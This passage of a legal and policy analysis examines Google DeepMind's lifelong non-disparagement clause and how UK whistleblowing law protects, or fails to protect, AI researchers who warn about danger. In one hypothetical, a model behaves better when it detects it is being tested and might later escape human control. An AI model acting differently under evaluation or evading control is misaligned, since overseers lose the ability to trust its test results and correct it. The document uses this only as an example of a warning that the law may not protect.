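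About four weeks after the recruiters had finished the task, a competing company offered them work. The non-competes had no detectable effect until the original employer reminded the recruiters of the terms they had signed. After the reminder, 36% fewer people worked for the competitor if their original offer had a prominent non-compete, and 52% fewer if it had a buried one, compared with people whose offer had none. The results were similar in places that enforce non-competes and places that do not. The researchers had also required that the company never enforce the clauses, so the clauses changed behaviour after the reminder even though they carried no legal risk.

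### From changing jobs to speaking out

None of these studies measured whether people keep criticism to themselves, so they cannot show how many warnings the DeepMind clause has prevented. Most of their subjects were ordinary American workers. A well-paid AI researcher can more easily afford a lawyer, and may feel a duty to warn the public that doesn't arise when someone is deciding whether to change jobs.

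In other ways, the deterrent may be stronger for speech than for joining a competitor. Someone who joins a competitor gets a salary, and perhaps an employer willing to pay her legal bills, whereas a critic usually gets neither. A critic also can't hide what she says publicly under her own name. And losing a lawsuit can cost more in England than in America, where each side normally pays only its own lawyers.

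People probably learn about enforcement in a similar way for both kinds of clause. Former employees who stay silent never find out whether Google would have sued them, just as employees who avoid competitors never find out that they were free to leave. The experiment also suggests that a clause may have little effect until someone mentions it. Many of Liguori's colleagues reread their contracts only after she resigned, and the publicity about the ban may have made some of them more cautious.

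*Deterring Unenforceable Terms*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, proposes legal penalties for companies that put clearly unenforceable terms into mass contracts, because companies are much better placed than the people who sign to work out what a court would enforce. The DeepMind clause may not be clearly unenforceable, in which case such a penalty would be of limited use here. But the research does support the staff's demand that Google delete the wording, because a clause can worry people even if a court would reject it.

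### Why employers want such clauses

A company has a legitimate interest in its reputation, and people believe insiders. A bitter former employee can mislead the public with a selective account that contains nothing false enough for a libel claim, and the company may be unable to rebut it without revealing secrets or private facts about the employee. But a ban on all criticism also protects the company from criticism it deserves, which is a lot for the public to give up to prevent some unfair articles.

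Employers also want staff to argue openly at work without fearing that a colleague will later publish what they said. This is a better reason, because safety work depends on hearing people's doubts, and people may stop voicing them if they expect to read them in a newspaper. But a confidentiality clause can already protect private discussions while leaving employees free to say what they think of a published contract.

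Some companies may worry that a critic will accidentally reveal secrets while making her case. Cowgill and colleagues ran the best available test of a similar worry by checking whether recruiters passed the first company's confidential résumés to its competitor. About 4% did. Removing the non-compete while keeping the confidentiality clause produced no detectable increase, and the results were precise enough to rule out even a small one. This counts against the assumption that a company needs a second, broader restriction to protect its secrets, although the study involved résumés rather than AI research, and working for a competitor rather than criticising an employer.

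A non-disparagement clause makes most sense in a settlement, where two sides who have fallen out want to stop attacking each other and one usually pays the other. A company can also reasonably expect some restraint from current employees. Neither case explains why someone who joins on good terms should promise never to criticize the company.

### A second cost of leaving

Some DeepMind staff in Britain also have non-competes. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that six months was common, including for people working on Gemini, and that some senior researchers faced the maximum of 12 months. DeepMind kept paying people during the non-compete. Google said it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

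A researcher who is paid not to work for a year may return to find her expertise out of date, because AI research moves quickly. A competitor may also not want to hold a job open for her that long. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind staff contacted him every week, desperate to escape their notice periods and non-competes.

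Non-competes have a clearer justification than the ban on criticism. Researchers know unpublished methods, and a competitor could benefit from that knowledge even if no one could prove a leak. The knowledge loses value as the field advances, which is a reason for non-competes to be temporary.

If an employee resigns in protest, the non-compete delays her next job in the field, and while it lasts her income may come from the company she wants to criticise. Speaking out then could put that income at risk and expose her to a lawsuit. Once the non-compete expires, she can join a competitor, but the ban on criticising Google still applies.

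## What UK whistleblowing law protects

Under UK law, a contract cannot stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which is roughly what most people mean by whistleblowing. The rules are in Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996, which Parliament added through the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. Google's ban on criticism has no end date, but the part that would block protected disclosures was void from the moment anyone signed it.

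The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a London researcher who speaks out only if she meets all of its tests. She must disclose information, and she must reasonably believe both that it tends to show one of the wrongs or dangers listed in the Act and that disclosing it is in the public interest. This makes it a qualifying disclosure. It becomes a protected disclosure only if she makes it to a recipient the Act accepts, and the conditions are much stricter for telling a newspaper than for telling her manager.

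The Act covers many contractors and agency staff as well as employees. It applies however long they have worked for the company, as the law firm Irwin Mitchell points out in *Protected disclosures* (2025).

### Information and opinion

The leading case on what counts as information is the Court of Appeal's *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018). Karen Kilraine, who managed education projects for the council, wrote to a council officer in 2009 that managers had tolerated bullying and that there had been "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour" towards her. The council later suspended her while it investigated whether she had made unfounded allegations, and made her redundant after its funding fell. She claimed it had mistreated her for whistleblowing. An employment tribunal ruled that her letter contained allegations and therefore no information.

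The Court of Appeal disagreed with that reasoning, because a statement can be both an allegation and information. But it held that a statement must contain enough specific facts that it could show something on the list. Kilraine still lost because her letter contained too few.

The judges discussed a hospital example from an earlier case. A nurse gives information if she reports that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks and that needles were lying around yesterday, but not if she says only that the hospital is breaking health and safety rules. Context can supply the missing details, though. If she makes the general claim while pointing at the needles, her manager knows what she means, and the Act can protect her.

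An AI researcher who wrote that Google doesn't take safety seriously would probably fail this test. She would do better to write that her team cancelled tests on Monday and released the model on Wednesday, but she would still have to connect those facts to something on the list.

The facts don't have to be secret. Drawing the recipient's attention to facts they already know counts as disclosing them, which helps anyone whose criticism rests on published facts. But the Act protects people who report facts, and many of the DeepMind staff also want to give opinions.

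### The list of wrongs and dangers

The list in section 43B covers criminal offences, breaches of a legal obligation, miscarriages of justice, danger to anyone's health or safety, damage to the environment, and deliberate concealment of anything else on the list. Parliament added sexual harassment in April 2026, according to the UK government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet*. The wrong or danger can be past, present or likely in the future. It can also be in another country, and a breach of foreign law counts.

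Danger to health or safety is probably the most useful category for AI researchers, because it doesn't require anyone to have broken the law. It also covers danger to "any individual", including patients, drivers and people in other countries as well as the researcher's colleagues.

A researcher may find it harder to get protection for a warning about a future danger. In *Kraus v Penna*, a case about a possible breach of the law, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "likely" meant more probable than not. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model will help someone build a biological weapon. On that reading, she does not believe that an attack is likely. She could reply that the Act refers to people being endangered, not harmed, and that a 5% chance of an attack already endangers people. This seems right in ordinary English, but a tribunal might not accept it.

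Breach of a legal obligation is also a broad category. It can include breach of contract, so a researcher could report that Google had not run tests it promised a customer. But Google's AI principles and other voluntary commitments don't become legal obligations just because the company published them. If Google broke one, the researcher would need to show that a contract or law required the same thing, or that the breach fell into another category, such as danger to health.

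A worker must also have a legal duty in mind when she speaks. Kilraine had complained in a separate email that her manager gave her no support when she reported a concern about child safeguarding. The email contained enough facts, but she could not show that she had any particular legal duty in mind when she wrote it. Her lawyers later pointed to duties in two Acts, but the Court of Appeal held that this was too late. The court added that the Acts required the council to make proper safeguarding arrangements, and that one unsupportive manager did not suggest it had failed to do so.

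Two kinds of disclosure do not qualify. One is a disclosure that is a crime to make, which could matter to anyone who handles officially secret material about military work. The other is a lawyer's disclosure of what a client told them in confidence while seeking legal advice.

### Reasonable belief and the public interest

The researcher must actually believe that her information tends to show the wrong or danger, and her belief must be reasonable. She can be mistaken and still be protected. If she reports a test result suggesting that a medical model is missing cancers, and the scans later turn out to have been mislabelled, her belief may still have been reasonable when she reported it. But tribunals consider what a person in her position would know, so they may expect an expert to notice an obvious flaw that a receptionist would miss.

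The worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Parliament added this condition in 2013 because workers had been able to claim whistleblower protection for complaints about breaches of their own employment contracts.

The Court of Appeal explained the condition in *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017), which the Whistleblowing International Network describes as the leading case. Mr Nurmohamed told his employer, an estate agency, about what he believed were accounting irregularities that had reduced his bonus and those of about a hundred colleagues. The firm argued that this was a private matter, but he won.

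According to the law firm Doyle Clayton's *When is a Whistleblowing Disclosure in the Public Interest?*, the character of the interest matters more than the number of people who share it. A tribunal can also consider how badly the wrong affects people, whether it was deliberate and how prominent the wrongdoer is. A warning that one of the world's largest companies had hidden a danger in a widely used product would easily satisfy the public interest requirement, but a complaint that Google had denied someone a promotion probably would not.

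The public interest does not have to be a worker's main motive. She can make a protected disclosure even if she dislikes her manager or hopes to embarrass the company. But if a tribunal finds she acted in bad faith, it can reduce her compensation by up to 25%.

### Who can receive the warning

A qualifying disclosure is most easily protected when it is made to the employer, because the Act then imposes no further conditions. If Google has authorised staff to report concerns through an outside body, such as a hotline run by another company, a report made that way counts as a disclosure to Google.

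A researcher can also make a qualifying disclosure to a lawyer while getting legal advice, with no further conditions. She can therefore show a solicitor her evidence, even if her contract appears to forbid this, before deciding whether to tell anyone else.

The researcher can take her concern outside Google to a prescribed person, a regulator or other body that UK law lists as a proper recipient of disclosures in its field. The Health and Safety Executive, for example, deals with dangers that arise from people's work. She must reasonably believe that her concern falls within the body's field, which can be difficult with AI because the list follows the boundaries of existing regulators. She must also reasonably believe that her information, and any allegation she makes, is substantially true. This is a higher standard than for a report inside the company, where the information only has to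 tend to show a problem.

These are the usual routes, according to UK government guidance. A worker's disclosure to a journalist, a campaign group or the public is protected only if it meets the conditions in section 43G or section 43H.

Section 43G again requires a reasonable belief that what she says is substantially true. She must not act for personal gain, and she must meet at least one of these conditions:

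- She reasonably believes that Google will punish her if she tells it or a prescribed person.
- No prescribed person covers the problem, and she reasonably believes that someone is likely to hide or destroy the evidence if she tells Google.
- She has already given substantially the same information to Google or a prescribed person.

Even then, it must be reasonable in all the circumstances for the researcher to go public. The tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the problem is and whether it is continuing. If she reported the problem earlier, the tribunal also considers what Google or the regulator did about it, and whether she followed any authorised procedure when she told Google. Another factor is whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality that Google owed to someone else. This could count against a researcher who revealed information about a hospital's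 patients or a military customer.

A former employee who sells her story could lose protection under the rule on personal gain. A £500 fee for an article would not necessarily disqualify her, because the test is whether she made the disclosure for the money. But a company trying to discredit her would mention the fee, so she would be safer not taking one.

Section 43H covers exceptionally serious problems. It lets a researcher go public without meeting the conditions listed above, even if she has not reported the problem first and does not fear punishment. She must still reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain and must behave reasonably, particularly in choosing whom to tell. The Act does not define "exceptionally serious". A hidden fault that could kill many people ought to qualify, but she cannot know in advance whether a tribunal will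 agree.

These rules may be an obstacle for the engineer who says Google unfairly dismissed him over his emails and flyers. His accusation about genocide could point to a criminal offence, which the Act would cover even if it took place abroad. But he would have to show that he gave enough facts to support the accusation. A tribunal might also decide that handing flyers to colleagues did not count as reporting a concern to Google, in which case he would probably have to rely on section 43G or 43H.

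### What happens to the clause

Section 43J of Part IVA makes any provision in an agreement between a worker and employer void "in so far as" it would prevent a protected disclosure, so the non-disparagement clause cannot block one. The section's heading mentions only duties of confidentiality, but its text covers any provision, including a ban on criticism. Google could not avoid it by moving the ban from the employment contract to a settlement signed when someone leaves.

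The phrase "in so far as" also means that most of the clause may survive. If an employee promises never to criticise Google, section 43J in effect adds an exception for protected disclosures and leaves the rest of the promise in place.

The section doesn't require Google to mention the exception in its contracts. An employee who reads a ban with no stated exceptions may believe it is fully binding, much as American workers often believe they are bound by non-competes that no court would enforce.

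To know whether section 43J applies to her, an employee has to judge whether she has given enough facts, whether they fall into a listed category, whether her beliefs are reasonable and whether she has chosen an acceptable recipient. If she gets one of these wrong, her non-disparagement clause may still bind her. She can pay a lawyer to assess her chances, but a tribunal or court will normally decide only after she has spoken and a dispute has begun.

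Suppose a former researcher publishes an article revealing that Google hid a dangerous fault, and in it she also calls the company's executives greedy and its products ugly. The disclosure of the fault may be protected, but the insults disclose no wrong or danger listed in the law. A sensible judge would be reluctant to punish her for a few harsh words around an important warning, but a cautious lawyer would probably still tell her to cut them.

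Parliament has chosen a simpler rule for allegations about harassment or discrimination. From 2027, a new section of employment law will void terms that stop workers from making them, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*. The section will not apply to agreements already signed.

### If Google retaliates

Section 47B of the Employment Rights Act 1996 also gives workers a right not to suffer a detriment, meaning harm done to them because of a protected disclosure. Discipline, a bad reference or a threat to sue can all be detriments. Without this protection, voiding the clause would be of limited use if Google could punish the researcher in some other way.

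An employee can claim against Google if her disclosure was a material factor in the decision that harmed her, even if Google also had other reasons. The Court of Appeal set this test in *Fecitt and others v NHS Manchester* (2011). Google has to show why it made the decision.

*Fecitt* also showed that the law did not make employers responsible when staff mistreated a whistleblower. Three nurses had reported that a colleague was exaggerating his qualifications, and other staff mistreated them for it. The nurses lost their case, partly because their employer was not responsible for their colleagues' behaviour. Parliament changed the law in 2013. Colleagues who mistreat a whistleblower at work can now be liable themselves, and so can the employer, even if it didn't know about the mistreatment. The employer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent it.

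Section 103A sets a separate test for dismissal, which is automatically unfair if the protected disclosure was the only or main reason for it. This is harder to prove than that the disclosure was a material factor, because the employer may be able to show that it dismissed the employee mainly for something else, such as poor work or the way she treated her colleagues.

For a detriment, the tribunal can award whatever compensation it considers just, including lost benefits and reasonable expenses. For dismissal, it can award lost earnings without the limit that applies in ordinary cases. That limit is the lower of a year's pay and a fixed cap, and the government will abolish it on 1 January 2027, as the law firm RWK Goodman explains in *The Employment Rights Act 2025*. The absence of a cap has mattered most to highly paid people, including many AI researchers.

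A dismissed employee can also ask for interim relief, an emergency order that can continue her pay until the full hearing. She must show that she is likely to win, and she must apply within seven days of losing her job. Few people can find a lawyer and prepare a case that quickly.

Other claims have a longer deadline. The government doubled it from three months to six for anything an employer does from 1 October 2026, according to Stevens & Bolton's *Employment tribunal time limits to double from October 2026* (2026). Each side normally pays its own costs in an employment tribunal, so a researcher who loses there is unlikely to owe Google the large legal bill she might face in the civil courts.

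Google could still take her to those courts for breaking the non-disparagement clause. She could use section 43J as a defence, and she might also be able to bring a tribunal claim arguing that the lawsuit was itself a detriment. Employers have contested such claims by citing a rule that normally stops people from being sued over what they do in legal proceedings. In *Suing whistleblowers for a breach of confidence is not a viable strategy*, the law firm SopherCo describes a case in which the court rejected this argument, holding that whistleblower protection overrides the rule because employers could otherwise escape liability by suing.

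That case was about confidentiality, but the same reasoning should apply equally to a non-disparagement clause. Google therefore has a reason to hesitate before suing over a warning that might be protected. The reasoning does not help someone whose article is not a protected disclosure.

The Act also does not protect an employee who reads the non-disparagement clause and stays silent. It protects workers whose employer harms them for making a disclosure, and she has not made one.

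### After the job ends

Former employees are protected too, although the courts took some time to settle this. In the main case, described by the trade union law firm Thompsons, Diana Woodward brought a claim against the bank Abbey National, where she had been a senior manager until it made her redundant in 1994. She complained in 2003 that the bank had since failed to give her references or help her find other work, because she had blown the whistle on its financial practices. The tribunal refused to hear her claim because an earlier Court of Appeal decision had ruled out claims over things that happened after a job ended.

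The Court of Appeal changed course in *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006) and let her claim go ahead. Lord Justice Ward said that protecting only current employees "simply makes no sense at all", Thomas (2006) reported in Personnel Today. He pointed out that a vengeful employer might well sack a whistleblower and then keep making her life difficult. The court ruled only on whether the tribunal could hear the case and did not decide whether the bank had done what she alleged.

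Woodward said she had blown the whistle while still working for the bank, but many of the people affected by Google's clause may want to speak for the first time after leaving. The Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted in *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013) that the law can also protect a disclosure made after a job ends. This fits the Act's definition of workers, which includes people whose employment has ended.

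In 2025 the appeal tribunal held that the protection covers former workers only where the detriment is closely connected to the employment relationship, according to Bell, Meyer and Larter (2025), lawyers at DAC Beachcroft. A lawsuit to enforce a promise in an old employment contract would seem to meet that test easily. The connection would be much weaker if a Google executive insulted a former researcher at a party ten years after she left.

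A researcher who moves to another lab also has some protection against her new employer. In *BP Plc v Elstone and Another* (2010), the appeal tribunal held that a worker could claim against his current employer for punishing him over a disclosure he had made in an earlier job. But outside the NHS, the Act generally doesn't protect job applicants, so a researcher may have no claim if a rival lab refuses to hire her because she blew the whistle on Google.

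### Four statements by a London researcher

Suppose a researcher at Google DeepMind in London has signed a lifelong promise not to criticise Google. The facts below are invented, and the results assume she can prove them.

| What she says | To whom | Is it protected? |
|---|---|---|
| Google hid a danger to patients | Google | Yes |
| Google hid a danger to patients | A newspaper | Uncertain, but probably if she told Google first and it did nothing |
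| Google skipped a safety test that the law required | Google | Yes, if she reasonably believes there was a legal duty |
| The AI race is reckless, and a lawful military contract is immoral | The public | No |

**A danger reported to Google.** The researcher works on a model that helps hospital doctors read brain scans. In March her team finds that the model misses 12% of strokes in patients under 40, compared with 3% in older patients. A manager deletes this result from the report for hospitals. The researcher emails Google's head of safety the date of the test, the figures and both versions of the report.

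This is a very clear case. She has given specific information about a danger to health and its concealment, with good evidence for both. The public interest is obvious, and her employer is an accepted recipient. She probably hasn't broken the non-disparagement clause, since she has said nothing in public. The main threat is retaliation, and if Google demoted or dismissed her over the email, she could take the company to a tribunal.

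**The same danger reported to a newspaper.** Suppose she waits six weeks, hears nothing and sends the figures to a health journalist. She has already told Google, so she meets one of the conditions in section 43G. The danger is serious and continuing, Google has done nothing about it and a health journalist is a sensible choice. If she takes no money and leaves out patients' names and the model's code, she has a strong case. Section 43J would then override both her confidentiality obligations and the ban on criticism.

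The outcome is still uncertain because a tribunal has to decide whether she acted reasonably. Google might argue that it was retesting the model and needed another month, or that she should have gone to a health regulator. She may not know about the retesting when she contacts the journalist.

Her position is weaker if she goes to the newspaper without telling Google. She could argue that she expected Google to punish her, but she would need evidence for that, and the deleted result only gives her some reason to distrust her managers. She could also rely on section 43H, since a hidden fault that leads doctors to miss strokes may well be exceptionally serious, but publishing on that basis without talking to a lawyer would be risky.

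**A breach of a legal duty.** The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Suppose the researcher learns that her team released such a model in Europe without the required evaluation. She tells her manager which tests the team skipped, when it released the model and which law she thinks it broke.

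This disclosure should qualify for protection, because a breach of foreign law counts and she has told her employer. She also avoids Kilraine's problem by naming the law. She does not need to be right about the European legislation, as long as her belief is reasonable.

UK whistleblowing law would probably not protect a researcher who reported skipped tests if only Google's own published safety policy required them, unless she could show that skipping them endangered someone. The same report, with the same evidence, could be protected if the tests were a legal requirement.

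She would also have a harder case if she told the public. She could use section 43G if she had already told Google and it had ignored her. But without evidence that the model was dangerous, a tribunal might decide that a missed test was not serious enough to justify going to the press.

Finally, suppose the researcher writes an opinion article arguing that AI companies are racing recklessly to build systems they don't understand, and that Google's contract with the Pentagon is lawful but immoral. The Act would almost certainly not protect her, though her argument may be correct and important. The article contains little specific information, immorality is not on the Act's list of wrongdoing, and she has accepted that the contract is lawful. Section 43J would leave the ban on criticism in place, and Google could try to enforce it, although a court would also have to consider her freedom of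 expression.

She might do better if she added facts, for example by explaining, from published documents, that a military targeting system built on Google's model often mistakes civilians for soldiers. This would be information about a danger to people's safety. It would not matter that the people were abroad, that the contract was lawful or that the documents were already public. She would still have to satisfy section 43G or 43H to publish it safely.

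Sofia Liguori's interviews pose a similar difficulty. She could point out that she raised Project Nimbus inside Google before speaking publicly, and that she was worried about people's lives. But she would have to show that she had already given Google substantially the same information, and that it was specific enough to connect Google's services to a danger or crime. Her broader view, that Google should not sell this technology to armed forces at all, would still be an opinion.

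## Where UK law leaves AI warnings unprotected

An AI company can do something dangerous in Britain without breaking any law written for AI. ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation, describes the British AI sector as unregulated and the companies' safety commitments as voluntary. The Labour government promised in 2024 to place binding requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill by the end of 2025. A lab could train a model that is very good at hacking, skip the tests it had promised to run and use the model internally for months. A researcher who objected might not be able to identify a legal duty that the lab had broken.

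LawAI, an American legal think tank, raised the same problem in comments on a California policy report, noting that some actions can seriously endanger the public without violating any existing law. It suggested protecting people who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Only a few US states have that standard, according to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to drafting American legislation. Britain's Employment Rights Act has had a similar category, danger to health or safety, since the 1990s.

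### Is "danger to health or safety" broad enough?

There is a fairly good case that UK law already protects warnings about the disasters AI researchers fear most. Engineered pandemics and attacks on power grids would endanger people's health, and Parliament did not have to foresee AI to protect warnings about such dangers.

An older law strengthens this case. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to run their businesses without exposing the public to health or safety risks, as far as reasonably practicable. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees over bacteria in a cooling system, ruling that prosecutors had to prove only a possible danger to the public, not that anyone had breathed in the bacteria. A researcher could argue that a lab breaches this duty as soon as it releases a hazardous model, even if disaster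 is unlikely. But it is unclear whether the duty covers what strangers do with software, and the researcher would need to have the duty in mind when she spoke.

Three hypothetical warnings show how much the category covers. In the first, a lab's tests find that people with no scientific training can use its new model to complete most of the steps needed to make a dangerous virus, and the lab plans to release the model next week. A tribunal would probably accept that a researcher's report of this falls within the category, because it gives specific facts about a hazard that already exists.

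The second warning is about a model that behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. The researcher who found this fears that a later version could escape human control and kill many people, and puts the chance at 10%. On the strict reading of "likely" in *Kraus v Penna*, the law would not protect her warning. A colleague who put the chance at 60% on the same evidence might be protected, provided that his belief was reasonable.

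This is a bad way to sort warnings because it favours confident people over careful ones and ignores how much harm is at stake. A warning of a 10% chance of a million deaths might not pass, even though a warning of a 60% chance that a warehouse robot will bruise someone's hand would. The researcher can improve her position by reporting what is already true. If hospitals are using the model now, she can say that its safety tests no longer show how it will behave with patients. But that leaves out her forecast, which may be the most important part of the warning.

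In the third case, an engineer learns that his company is selling a government a system that profiles peaceful protesters, and a lawyer has confirmed that the system is legal. Nobody's health is in danger, so the category does not apply. Many worries about AI and democracy also fall outside it, unless the conduct breaks some other law.

The category is therefore broad enough to cover a grave danger that someone can demonstrate today. It is much less reliable for early warnings, which leave the most time to act. A court could partly fix this by ruling that a small chance of a catastrophe is itself a danger, but a researcher would have to risk her career to find out whether it would.

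### No regulator for advanced AI

The British government's AI Security Institute could understand such a warning because it employs technical specialists who study and test advanced models. But the government's official list of prescribed persons, *Whistleblowing*, as updated in November 2025, did not include the institute or have any entry for AI.

Several bodies on the list cover particular uses of AI. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency takes reports about medical devices, so it would be the natural place to report a model that misses strokes on brain scans. Ofcom covers online services regulated under the Online Safety Act 2023, the Information Commissioner covers data protection, and the Competition and Markets Authority covers harm to consumers. None of them clearly covers a general-purpose model that could help someone make a virus.

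The Health and Safety Executive and local councils can both receive reports about risks to the public from people's work. The Executive's remit is limited to workplaces where it enforces the law, and councils usually do that job in offices. The correct recipient for a warning about an advanced AI model may therefore be the local council. A report to the council might well satisfy the law, but its inspectors, who also cover shops and restaurants, would struggle to assess it.

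Members of Parliament offer a better route. *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* (2014) lets any member of the House of Commons receive a disclosure about any matter it lists for another body. A researcher who tells an MP about a danger to the public therefore does not have to work out whether the council or the Executive is responsible. The MP cannot inspect a lab, but can question ministers and raise the matter in Parliament.

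If she went to the AI Security Institute instead, she would normally have to meet the same strict conditions as someone who tells a newspaper. A tribunal would surely consider the institute a more reasonable choice than a newspaper, but reasonableness is only one of the conditions. The allowance for problems that no prescribed person covers might not help her either, because Google could argue that the council was a prescribed person.

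Ministers could close this gap quickly. They amended the list through UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* (2026), which they signed on 28 April and which was due to take effect on 2 June. The procedure did not require a vote, although either House could object. The new prescribed persons included the regulators of solicitors (SRA, 2026) and private security (SIA, 2026), and a standards body for film, television, music and theatre (CIISA, 2026). The order does not appear to have added the AI Security Institute.

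A body does not need regulatory powers to join the list, which already includes the NSPCC, a children's charity. Ministers could therefore add the institute before deciding what it should become. ControlAI wants it to be an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards, while the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* calls for an independent technical body.

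One reasonable objection to adding the institute now is that it depends on companies choosing to let it test their models, and they may be less open with a body that also collects complaints from their staff. Carefully separating the two jobs might reduce this problem, but it would not help much if the institute received an alarming report and had no power to act on it.

### Compensation after the damage

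Even a researcher who meets every test in the Act usually gets help only after her employer has harmed her. Paterson's *Whistleblowing Effectiveness Review*, a law firm's summary of research for the government, reports that about 4% of whistleblowing claims succeed at employment tribunals. Claimants' legal costs can reach tens or hundreds of thousands of pounds. The low success rate won't encourage anyone deciding whether to speak, though it makes claimants' prospects look somewhat worse than they are, because many settle or withdraw before a judgment.

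The research, *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain* by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, draws on evidence gathered in late 2023 from six focus groups and from interviews with 14 whistleblowers, 8 employers' representatives and 13 people from prescribed bodies. These methods are useful for learning how the system fails people but poorly suited to measuring how often it does. The researchers reached no formal conclusion on whether the law works. In its account of the findings, Irwin Mitchell's *How effective is the law at protecting whistleblowers?* (2025) also highlights tribunal delays and short deadlines that can shut people out.

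A tribunal can decide whether Google punished a researcher for her warning, but it has no power to investigate the model she warned about, according to a submission to UK Parliament on a proposed duty of candour. An award of money two years later would not stop a lab from releasing a hazardous model. Whistleblowers also cannot get legal aid for these claims, according to the same submission.

The law also leaves out the outside organisations that AI companies hire to test their models, which are among those best placed to find problems. An individual tester has some protection against her own employer. But if Google stopped giving work to a testing company because it had reported a danger, the company could not bring a whistleblowing claim, since it is not a worker. The managers of testing companies therefore have a financial reason to keep their reports mild. Ganz and Koch want the law to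 protect these organisations as well as their staff.

### Where reform stands

In February 2026 the employment minister, Kate Dearden, told Parliament in a written answer that the whistleblowing framework might not be operating as effectively as it should (Dearden, *Disclosure of Information*, 2026). In April she said that the government would hold a consultation in the summer. The consultation opened on 12 October (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Whistleblowing*, 2026).

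The consultation covers the whistleblowing framework and a scheme to pay people who report economic crimes to the Serious Fraud Office. The payments would not help an AI researcher unless her warning was about something like fraud. In response to the wider questions, she and her colleagues could ask for a prescribed person for AI or a clearer rule on future dangers. Grant Thornton's suggestions in *Appendices A to K* already include creating more prescribed persons for particular sectors. But the consultation does not commit the government to any change, and most changes to the Act would need time in Parliament.

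Protect, a charity that gives whistleblowers free legal advice, wants employers to have a duty to investigate what their staff report. The House of Lords voted for such a duty during debate on the Employment Rights Bill, according to Protect's *Free, confidential whistleblowing advice*. It would have applied to organisations with more than 50 staff or a turnover above £10 million, including Google, but it is not in the final Act.

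Protect (2025) estimates that ignored warnings cost taxpayers at least £426 million across three scandals: the Post Office's faulty Horizon software, the collapse of the contractor Carillion and the murders by the nurse Lucy Letby. The estimate is rough, because it comes from a campaigning charity and depends on what would have happened if someone had listened. But in each case people did speak up and their organisations failed to act. Alex Turner had a similar experience when he sent Google's policy staff his proposals on military AI and waited for an answer. A duty to investigate might have forced a reply to a report of wrongdoing, though probably not to a policy proposal like his.

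Other campaigners want an Office of the Whistleblower, a single public body to oversee how employers and regulators treat people who report wrongdoing. It could tell an AI researcher who should receive her warning. McAuley's *UK Whistleblowing Protections* describes a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher rather than the government, that was a step towards more centralised protection. Backbenchers have proposed the office several times, but such bills seldom pass without government support, and none had created the office when the consultation opened.

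An AI safety law could help whistleblowers as much as a whistleblowing law. If Parliament required labs to test their most powerful models, a researcher who reported skipped tests would not have to persuade a tribunal that disaster was likely. The law would also need to cover models that companies use only internally, because otherwise the lab with the hacking model could still lawfully skip its tests.

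Ganz and Koch wrote their guide for CARMA, a research group, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports AI company insiders who raise concerns. The guide is aimed at American law, but it also shows where British law is weak. Ganz and Koch want the agencies that receive AI warnings to have technical experts, which few local councils can offer. They also want courts to presume that a company is retaliating if it punishes someone within 90 days of a disclosure. Britain already gives warnings to the public more protection than they propose for the United States. They don't recommend protecting public disclosures there because no American law has done so.

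### The new limits on gagging terms

The Employment Rights Act 2025 shows that Parliament can restrict contract terms that silence people when it wants to. The Act added sexual harassment as a category in whistleblowing law, with effect from 6 April 2026. Protect's *Impact Report 2025* (2026) presents this addition as a clarification. A report of harassment must still pass the other whistleblowing tests, including the public interest test.

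The rule against gagging terms about harassment and discrimination, due to start in 2027, is stronger. It protects allegations as well as information, so workers won't have to give the detailed facts that Karen Kilraine lacked. It also covers what they say about how their employer responded. They won't have to show that speaking serves the public interest or choose a recipient from a list. Ministers can exempt some agreements, which may help victims who want confidentiality.

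The rule will not protect warnings about AI safety, because it applies only to harassment and discrimination. If a researcher joins a lab in 2028 and signs a promise never to criticise it, the promise could not stop her from telling a newspaper that her manager harassed her. But if she told the newspaper that he had rushed out a dangerous model, she would still have to argue about likelihood, public interest and whether she should have gone to the council first.

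Parliament could write a similar rule for AI. But while a woman who describes how her manager treated her is mostly telling her own story, a researcher who describes a dangerous model may reveal how to misuse it or expose security weaknesses that the lab has not fixed. That is a good reason for a rule on AI to void bans on criticism but leave confidentiality clauses alone.

If Parliament also copied the exemption for agreements already signed, a rule for AI would protect future recruits but leave DeepMind's current and former staff bound by theirs.

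## What Google has changed and what it has only promised

Google has dropped the lifelong ban on criticism from its contracts for new recruits. The ban is still in the contracts of people who signed earlier, and Google has only promised not to enforce it after they leave.

### What Google has said

This non-enforcement promise became public on 6 November 2026, when Breese reported that a Google executive had told UK staff that week that the company would not enforce the clause against workers who criticise it after leaving. Google presents non-enforcement as its existing practice, and none of the coverage mentions Google suing a former employee over the clause. Breese's openDemocracy article calls the promise a U-turn, which would be right if Google had previously meant to sue people.

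Other outlets paraphrase Google differently. Radar Digital writes that the company "does not apply" the restriction to former employees, and The A.V. Club writes that Google doesn't plan to enforce it. The difference could matter in court, because a company that says it will not do something has made a promise, while one that says it doesn't do it, or has no plans to, may only have described its habits or intentions.

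A spokesperson confirmed to The Washington Post that Google had recently removed the part of its standard terms for new recruits that extended the ban beyond their employment. New recruits therefore still seem to promise not to criticise Google while they work there. Radar Digital presents the new terms as a response to the protest, but "recently" could also mean before Liguori resigned. International Business Times UK reported on 5 November that existing contracts had not changed.

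The spokesperson also told the Post, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility," and pointed to internal channels where staff can report problems.

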